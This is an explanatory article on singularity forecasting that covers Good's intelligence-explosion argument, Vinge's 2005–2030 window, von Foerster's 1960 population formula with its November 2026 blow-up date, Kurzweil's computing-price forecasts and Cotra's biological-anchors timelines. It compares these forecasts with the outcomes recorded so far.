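# Forecasting a technological singularity, and how far AI progress can be predicted

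## What a singularity is and what a forecast of one has to say

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technical change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs fail. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes as good as the best human researchers and takes over the design of its own successors, so progress is no longer limited by the pace of human work. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have predicted dates for a singularity since the 1960s. Some of those dates have passed without one, and several others fall in the 2020s.

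### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's window

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops making sense. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied it to history in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his colleague. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention machines smarter than people. Ulam found most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War amazingly correct, but the calamity that von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

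In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good argued that anyone able to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", by which Good meant far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought the odds were against it.

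Three years later came the version that everyone quotes. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
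2. Such a machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine can design better machines than any person can. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design one better than itself.
5. Each better machine can do the same in its turn, so machine intelligence rises in an "intelligence explosion" and leaves human intelligence far behind.

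The second half of step 4 follows the philosopher David Chalmers, whose paper *The Singularity* (2010) spelled out what Good had left implicit. Step 5 is the weak point, because "better" doesn't specify how much better. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by 10 per cent, the third on the second by 5 per cent, the fourth on the third by 2.5 per cent, and so on for ever. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the total improvement over the first levels off at about 21 per cent. An explosion needs gains that do not dwindle like this, and Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the argument on this point, calling its growth assumptions implausible.

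Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In a 1983 magazine piece, which Singularity Weblog quotes, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. The first three depend largely on computer hardware. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because hardware had improved steadily for decades. The writer Charles Platt had complained to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if this happened before 2005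 or after 2030.

Vinge's window depends on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, and experts of the day disagreed about that by seven orders of magnitude. He reported that most participants at a workshop in August 1992 agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, so between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so hardware would have to go well past the brain's level first. As of December 2026, the window has four years left.

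### Three meanings that can come apart

In the strictest sense, a singularity is a date at which some curve reaches infinity. Chalmers quotes an example from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. In this example, computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and at some point machines of human ability become the designers. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. If this continues without end, the times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years. Yudkowsky predicted the singularity for 2021, but he marked the essay obsolete long before then.

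Vinge used the word in a second sense, for a horizon beyond which prediction fails. He called the singularity a point "where our models must be discarded" because he thought nobody could work out what a much greater intelligence would do. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) traces this use to black holes rather than to mathematics, since an observer outside a black hole cannot see past its edge. The third meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, defined by its mechanism of machines designing better machines. Chalmers takes this as the core sense of the term, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

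Any of the three can occur without the others. A population formula published in 1960 reaches infinity in November 2026 and doesn't involve thinking machines. A single superhuman system that never improved itself might be enough to make human affairs unpredictable, which would be a horizon without an explosion. An explosion need not reach infinity at any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of a quantity A that grows at the rate A × log A. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, about 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at every date.

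The differences matter to a forecaster because each meaning of "singularity" supports different predictions. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted writers on the subject into three schools (accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion) and pointed out that their strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecast that extends today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon school's claim that a world run by greater minds can't be predicted. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school's claim that such minds would make progress faster than the old trend.

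People can still predict when a horizon will arrive, even if they can't predict what comes after it. Parents know to within a few weeks when a child will be born without knowing what the child will be doing at forty. Vinge likewise gave a window for an event whose aftermath he called unknowable. To do so, he needed only the developments leading up to the event to be predictable. In a mailing-list post, *Re: The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) made the related point that prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the starting year, and that believers in a singularity make the stronger claim that a particular date is special. The ordinary limit on prediction moves forward as the years pass, but anyone who holds that there is a horizon in 2030 has to hold that people in 2029 will see no further past it than people in 1993 did.

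A forecast also has to give a speed. In another message of the same year, Hanson (*Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*) argued that the whole dispute was about timing, since most people would grant that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, while Vinge was suggesting a few years. Chalmers's version of Good's argument allows much more time. It goes from human-level AI to AI beyond the best human, then to AI as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step comes "soon after" the one before, by which Chalmers means decades. His conclusion would be true even if the rise took most of a century, which would give people two or three generations to adjust.

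A sharp singularity is a much narrower concept, in which AI goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing all people within about a year. There is no theoretical reason to choose exactly one year, but this working definition separates scenarios where institutions have time to react from those where they have almost none.

### Three curves that start alike

Forecasts from trends depend on the shape of the curve. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the blow-up date. A logistic curve is S-shaped, rising quickly and then leveling off at a ceiling. The table shows one example of each, all starting at 1 and reaching 2 after ten years.

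| Year | Exponential, doubling every 10 years | Hyperbolic, blow-up in year 20 | Logistic, ceiling at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.0 | infinite | 3.5 |
| 40 | 16.0 | no value | 6.5 |

The formulas are 2^(t/10) for the exponential, 20/(20 − t) for the hyperbola and 8/(1 + 7 × (3/7)^(t/10)) for the logistic curve, where t is the year. During the first ten years the three columns never differ by more than 8 per cent, and few measurements of technical progress are that exact. After fifteen years the hyperbola is well above the other two, but the exponential and the logistic curve are still within 5 per cent of each other. With a higher ceiling, they stay close for longer. If the ceiling is 1,000 instead of 8 and the first doubling still takes ten years, the logistic curve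 is only about 1 per cent below the exponential after forty years.

The curves look alike early on because their growth rates are nearly the same. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so dA/dt = kA. A logistic curve has an extra factor, 1 − A/ceiling, which is close to 1 while A is small. The hyperbola in the table has an extra factor of A, which hardly matters until A has grown a good deal. Ord uses the more general equation dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 gives exponential growth and any p above 1, even 1.01, gives a blow-up date. Sandberg's (2009) review of growth models, *An overview of models of technological singularity*, likewise found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Early data therefore can't show whether growth will level off, stay exponential or blow up, and a forecaster usually has to decide by arguing about causes.

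Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that the quantity will actually become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. The usual view is that the model stops fitting before its blow-up date, because a limit that was negligible at first becomes dominant. The model can still be good if it fitted over a large range of values before then. The blow-up date is best read as the date by which the model must have stopped fitting. What follows could as easily be a ceiling as a new kind of growth.

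### What a forecast has to state

For others to test a forecast, its author has to name the event, say how to measure it, give a probability for each date and list the assumed conditions.

A forecast has to specify the event first because similar events are easy to confuse. Human-level AI, AI that surpasses every person, and a singularity could arrive decades apart. In a forum discussion titled *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, the original poster says a slow singularity is already under way, and a commenter replies that there is "in fact, no singularity at this point". They were looking at the same AI systems, but only the original poster used "singularity" to mean a gradual acceleration.

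A forecast needs a measure for deciding whether it came true. Good's definition is very strict, because a machine is not ultraintelligent if any person still beats it at a single intellectual activity. Vinge's phrase, "greater than human intelligence", is so loose that when his window closes in 2030, two fair judges could disagree about whether his forecast had come true. Chalmers had to assume that intelligence is one property on which systems can be ranked, and conceded that people might question this. A forecaster avoids the problem by naming particular tasks, a pass mark and a judge.

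Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities, because "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent or 95. The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, a forecaster who had said 51 per cent would have received a penalty of 0.26, barely more than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent, and one who had said 95 per cent would have received 0.90. Good's own score cannot be computed because he gave no number. Vinge gave none either when critics asked him to be more definite. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) ranks a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely abrupt one, as most likely, and no singularity as second, since people might never learn to manage complex software.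 A single date has a similar defect, because it does not show whether the forecaster would be astonished by a delay of five years or of fifty.

Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of will to build such machines, and active prevention. He does not count everything that might stop a singularity as a defeater, because the claim would then be true whatever happened. Vinge assumed that competition between states and companies would defeat any attempt at prevention. A forecaster can reasonably make either assumption if they state it beforehand, but the choice affects the probability they give. For example, suppose someone gives superintelligence a 60 per cent chance of arriving by some date if no government intervenes, and no chance otherwise. If they also think there is an even chance that no government will intervene, their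 overall forecast is 30 per cent.

A forecast can fail before its date arrives if its author has said what should happen along the way. Vinge did this in 1993, when he wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips.

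## The 1960 calculation that put infinity in November 2026

In 1960, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a population formula in *Science* that reaches infinity in November 2026. It is the clearest example of a forecast that sets a date for infinite growth, because the paper gave a mechanism and a margin of error, and demographers have since supplied 66 years of counts to test it against.

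### From coalitions to infinity

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the simplest model of population growth, dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate per head (births minus deaths). If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If a falls linearly as N rises, the population follows a logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes quite well.

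For humans the paper reverses this assumption. Creatures that can communicate can also form coalitions, until the whole population behaves like a single player in a game against nature. More people might then make a more effective coalition, with better protection from hazards and better living conditions. So the paper lets the growth rate rise with numbers:

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. Putting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k), which has the same form as Ord's growth equation with an exponent above 1. Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating gives N^(−1/k) = (a₀/k)(t₀ − t), where t₀ is a constant of integration. Rearranged, this is

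N = K/τ^k, with τ = t₀ − t and K = (k/a₀)^k.

τ is the number of years left until t₀, and as it shrinks to zero, N goes to infinity. The growth rate per head works out as k/τ. If k is 1, the population grows by 1 per cent a year when a century remains and by 10 per cent a year when a decade remains. The doubling time is then half of the time remaining. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

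To estimate the constants, the three authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copies of one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99, with t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years.

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of error runs from 2021 to 2032, so the fit could not single out a year, let alone a day. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date is a joke.

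### The formula against the count

The table compares the formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual count | Formula divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.93 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.13 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 |

For three decades the formula's predictions were too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the blow-up date. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), it began to fall behind around 1993. On 13 November 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion.

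The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. According to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), the world's growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1970. The formula gives only 1.7 per cent for that year, so the real population was growing faster than the formula predicted. From about 1980 the formula's rate is above 2.1 per cent, while the real rate was falling. But by 1974 the real population was about half a billion above the formula's figure, and it stayed above it until the early 1990s. A forecaster who checked only the number of people would have thought the formula sound for about twenty years after the growth rate stopped rising.

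### Why falling births broke it

The population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, and the death rate cannot fall below zero. For a long time people could raise the growth rate by keeping more children alive, as the coalition argument would predict. Once few children die, the growth rate can keep rising only if the birth rate rises too. In 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people. At that birth rate, the population could grow by at most 3.5 per cent a year, even if nobody died, and the formula requires faster growth than that from just before 2000. Higher birth rates could have postponed the failure, but only until 2024, when the growth the formula requires passes 50 per cent a year. That is how fast the population would grow if every woman and girl alive had one child a year and nobody died.

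The birth rate fell instead of staying constant, so population growth dropped below the curve earlier and more gradually than these limits required. Mapping Ignorance reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. In the interview with Gibbs, Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

This is true of the equation, but the paper's last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a fixed level. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The paper predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates then fell by about that much without any worldwide control, although the population is still growing. The equation could not allow for this because it makes growth depend only on the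 size of the population.

In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) quotes at length a letter he found in von Foerster's papers. A woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote it in the month of publication, and she identified what was missing. She told von Foerster that women like her had no real choice about how many children they had, and that if they were allowed that choice, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

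It is still unclear how seriously the authors meant the forecast. MacEachern notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never publicly dropped the deadpan tone, but also that as a researcher in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves) he had good reason to argue for deliberate self-regulation. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers the paper tongue-in-cheek and thinks von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. The 1960 paper's subtitle supports this, because it says that population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has for two millennia, a condition that turned out to be false. In 1962 the three authors replied to critics in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The distinction between projections and forecasts is fair, but it means that the formula alone gave no probability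 for anything that might happen in 2026.

### Later fits and other dates

Two groups of physicists refitted the curve in 2025 with far more data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N against time, where N is the world population. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date the hyperbola goes to infinity. From about 1700 to 2000, the points lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030. After 2000 they curve above it, so Yakovenko concludes that hyperbolic growth ended around 2000.

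In Yakovenko's data, the population before 1700 followed a much slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. This counts against the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, because extending the pre-industrial curve would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries. The two thousand years of good fit in 1960 seem to combine two growth patterns, and the steeper one is only about three centuries old.

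Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, looked at growth rates instead of total population. They found hyperbolic growth from about 1680 to 1966, with a blow-up date of 2026, and a steady slowdown since. They put the end of hyperbolic growth more than thirty years earlier than Yakovenko does, although the population histories are much the same. The difference reflects the same lag between growth rate and total population that made the 1960 formula still seem accurate into the 1990s.

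Yakovenko also makes a new forecast in which the population stays finite. He replaces the time left, t₀ − t, with √((t₀ − t)² + 32²), which never gets below 32 years. The resulting curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. The United Nations' 2024 medium projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's curve falls because the square-root formula is symmetric, and we can't tell from data before the peak whether the decline will mirror the rise. Yakovenko concedes that the decline might come a decade or two later than 2030.

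Johansen and Sornette had already shown how much a date can depend on the choice of curve. They found that world population, world economic output and several stock indices had all grown faster than exponentially. The best fit of a plain power law to population gave a blow-up date of 2078. When they added a term for oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, the best fit moved to 2056. To see how stable this was, they dropped a few data points from one end or the other and refitted, which led to their published figure of 2052 ± 10. One of the eight data sets, which stopped at 1970, gave a clearly different answer, and they left it out of the range. The ten-year margin therefore reflects how much the date moves when a few points are missing, but not the 22-year shift from changing the formula.

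Johansen and Sornette interpreted the singularity as a change of regime, which friction and the system's finite size smooth out. They took the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that the change had begun. This is reasonable physics, but it makes the date hard to test, since both faster and slower growth would be consistent with it. Their curve for the Dow Jones share index is easier to check. It put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024.

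Other researchers have fitted curves to lists of turning points. The physicist Alexander Panov listed revolutions in the history of life and civilisation and found that the gaps between them shrink by a roughly constant factor, so the dates converge on a single point. In 2018 the anthropologist Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and to a similar one by the physicist Theodore Modis, and the curves reach infinity in 2027 and 2029. Korotayev took these dates to mark the end of the acceleration, after which the pace of change would slow. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who compile such lists know far more about recent events and tend to divide recent history more finely. A list that covers four billion years of life but gives several entries to the last few centuries will converge on a date near its author's own time, almost regardless of what happened.

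Another weakness of a smooth curve like von Foerster's is that a forecaster can't tell from it whether a slowdown is ordinary bad luck or a sign that the model is wrong. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) addressed this by fitting world economic output since 10,000 BCE with an equation that adds random shocks at every moment, and so produces a range of possible histories. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. A forecaster can use this kind of model to calculate how unusual the slower growth of recent decades would be if the model were right.

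### What a close fit to the past can show

According to Johansen and Sornette, the world's population took more than 1,600 years to double from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to double from 1 billion to 2 billion, and 47 years to double from 2 billion to 4 billion. No exponential curve fits those figures, so von Foerster and his co-authors were right that growth had sped up. Modern refits with better data support this conclusion for the industrial period.

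The same data are very weak evidence for or against a ceiling. If growth had been hyperbolic with a logistic ceiling at 100 billion people, the ceiling would have lowered the growth rate by 3 per cent in 1960, when 3 billion people were alive. That is far too small to detect in estimates that scatter by 7 per cent. Old population figures are also weak evidence that growth followed a smooth curve, because the figures were partly generated from smooth curves. Johansen and Sornette note that estimates for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model.

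The 1960 paper presented its extrapolation as modest, only 4 per cent beyond the last observation, because its data covered almost two thousand years and the blow-up was less than seventy years away. But years are a poor measure of how far a hyperbola is being extrapolated. The formula's population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times before the blow-up date. Extended backwards, the same formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Its prediction of an infinite population in 2026 had no better support than that date.

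A fit also can't establish the cause. Von Foerster credited communication for the growth, while Yakovenko credits fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. Both explanations fit the curve. In Yakovenko's equations, fuel supports more people and more people burn more fuel, so the linear relationship doesn't show which came first. The cause matters for judging whether the old acceleration could return.

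### Could AI restart the loop?

In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) treats population and technology as a loop in which more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people. The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children. Economies kept growing, but the gains went into machines such as tractors, which can't invent anything. Alexander thinks AI could close the loop again, because money could directly buy more AIs that do research.

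The title is about ten years early, since the growth rate peaked in 1970, but the argument does not depend on the exact year. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher raises A by a fixed percentage a year, so dA/dt = cRA. In the old loop, R grew in proportion to A, so dA/dt was proportional to A², which is hyperbolic growth. When R stops growing, A grows exponentially, which is roughly how the world economy has behaved since the 1960s. If companies can spend a constant share of a growing economy on AI researchers, R rises with A again and growth becomes hyperbolic again.

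Growth is hyperbolic only if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Suppose the percentage gain per researcher is proportional to 1/A^β, where A is the level of technology. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(2−β). With β = 0.5 growth is still hyperbolic, with β = 1 it is only exponential, and with β = 1.5 technology grows with the square of time, which is much slower. Alexander notes that growth has not accelerated even though a rising share of people have become researchers, and that the easy discoveries are made first. This suggests β is well above zero, but doesn't show whether β is above or below 1 for AI.

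AI must also be able to do all of a researcher's work. If people still have to do a tenth of the work on every project and their number is fixed, even unlimited AI can make research at most ten times faster. In the equation, R would rise tenfold and stop, and growth would again be exponential, though faster. That would transform the world, but it would not produce a blow-up date. Alexander's version assumes that AI, unlike a tractor, can replace a researcher completely.

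Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the population curve. They propose human population growth as a model for AI growth and expect general constraints to prevent a singularity in both. But they fit no data on AI, and population growth slowed because people decided to have fewer children, which has no obvious counterpart in copying software. A new person also needs about twenty years to become a researcher, while a copy of an AI system can start work as soon as hardware is available. The closest equivalent to a limit on births would be how fast companies can build chip factories and power stations. If Yakovenko is right that cheap energy drove the steep part of the population curve, that limit could matter as much for AI as the number of researchers that money can buy.

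## Dating human-level AI from computing power

If chips and electricity limit how many AI researchers money can buy, the growth of computing power is a natural thing to extrapolate. Vinge relied on it for his window, and later forecasters turned it into a method. They estimate how much computation human-level intelligence needs, project how much computation money will buy in each future year, and read off the year in which the supply reaches the requirement. If the supply doubles every D years,

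waiting time = D × log₂(requirement ÷ present supply).

If human-level AI needs 1,000 times as much computation as the best machines now provide, computing power must double about ten times. That would take about ten years if it doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years. If the requirement is ten times higher, computing power must double another 3.3 times, which delays the date by 3.3 years in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

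A tenfold error is therefore fairly harmless, but estimates of the brain's speed differ by much more than that. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, cites a range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, a span of 38 doublings. A wrong doubling time, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the whole wait in proportion. In the example, mistaking a two-year doubling time for a one-year one makes the forecast ten years too early, and the error grows with the gap in computing power.

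### Kurzweil's dates and the price of computing

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations a second. According to Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the test for 2029 is whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, under detailed rules that Kurzweil published in 2002. He defines the singularity as people merging with AI through a brain-computer interface with millions of channels. He expects this sixteen years after human-level AI, so he is not forecasting a sharp singularity.

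In 1999, Kurzweil had already forecast human-level AI for 2029. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) gives the threshold in that forecast as a trillion operations a second. This is one ten-thousandth of the 2005 estimate for the brain, and Turchin notes that the AI chip in a 2021 iPhone could already perform 15 trillion. The figure is therefore either a slip or was far too low.

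Kurzweil derived the date 2045 from the price of computing. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 operations a second by the mid-2040s, equal to the capacity of ten billion human brains. The machines built in a single year would then have a billion times the computing capacity of all humanity. He didn't explain why a billion was the right multiple, but replacing it with a million or a trillion would move the date by less than seven years, because he expected computing power per dollar to double about every eight months, starting from 10^16 operations a second for $1,000 in 2023.

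The bigger problem was the pace of improvement. By Kurzweil's own data, computing in 2023 cost about a hundred times what he had forecast. Letters from Prometheus projects that $1,000 will buy at most 10^19 operations a second in 2045, a ten-millionth of his forecast. A 2011 estimate had seemed to support him. Two researchers found that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. If that trend had continued, it would have produced roughly Kurzweil's total for the mid-2040s, but this meant extending 21 years of data by another 38.

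Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Korotayev refitted, argues that trends like these are logistic. According to Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, he fitted a logistic curve to 28 historical milestones and used it to date future ones. On such a curve, milestones get closer together until the midpoint and then spread out again, so anyone who extends the first half exponentially will predict each later milestone too early. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology levels off. But according to Fisher and Severini (2025) in *Making AI Inevitable*, he replies that a new technology with a steeper S-curve takes over each time, and that progress across the whole series stays exponential.

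The two men therefore disagree about whether successors will keep arriving in time. In computing they have so far. As it became harder to shrink transistors, graphics chips and then specialised AI chips took over much of the work, and companies began to spend far more. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. On a logistic curve, yearly additions shrink after the midpoint. These were still growing, so computing capacity had not reached its midpoint by mid-2026. But the same figure was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, so growth has slowed, whereas Kurzweil's argument requires it to speed up. Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to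 mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that pace to slow.

Kurzweil's forecast also depends on software. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that nobody could write the necessary programs without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that this understanding would not advance exponentially. The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake".

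The brake may well be a fair description of neuroscience, but engineers avoided it in AI by training large neural networks on huge amounts of data without knowing how the brain thinks. They still understand only parts of how the finished networks work, yet those networks can now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The brake is a better objection to Kurzweil's second date, because connecting millions of channels to a living brain does require detailed knowledge of the brain.

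Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as telling Fortune in November 2026 that machine thinking is a way for people to expand who they are and "will expand exponentially", but he gave no dates. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has no new numerical forecast for the price of computing.

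His record suggests that he tends to be early. Volunteers from the web forum LessWrong checked 172 predictions that he made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 42 per cent true and 46 per cent false, with the rest too vague to settle. For 2019 they checked 105 and judged only 24 per cent true. But many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020. His forecast for 2029 may do better, partly because his price curve doesn't account for companies that spend billions of dollars on one AI system. They don't have to wait until $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing.

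### Cotra's biological anchors

Kurzweil estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind. A computer that fast would still need training, and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation that would take. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is about transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. She measured training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 FLOP.

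Nobody knew how much computing power would be required, so Cotra used six guesses from biology and gave each a weight. The table is based on the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculations from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
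| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Calculations in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. The three horizon anchors assume a network that does about as many calculations per second of experience as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. That could be a second or two if the network is learning to finish a sentence, but decades if it is learning to plan a career. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty.

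To estimate the supply of computing power, Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the number of calculations needed for a given performance every two to three years. Her combined estimates gave an 8 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

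Two years later she moved her median to 2040, mainly because she had adopted a less demanding threshold. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of AI research, since the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. This also made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because a programmer can test many changes to code within minutes.

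### What the retrospectives found

Scott Alexander examined Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He credits her with seeing that progress would come from ever more computation, and with roughly predicting the boom in data centres. Her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3.0.

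Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress in her forecast because large groups of researchers had been optimising for that one narrow benchmark, and because a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. This adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error on algorithms, and most of the rest comes from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Cotra had written in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component.

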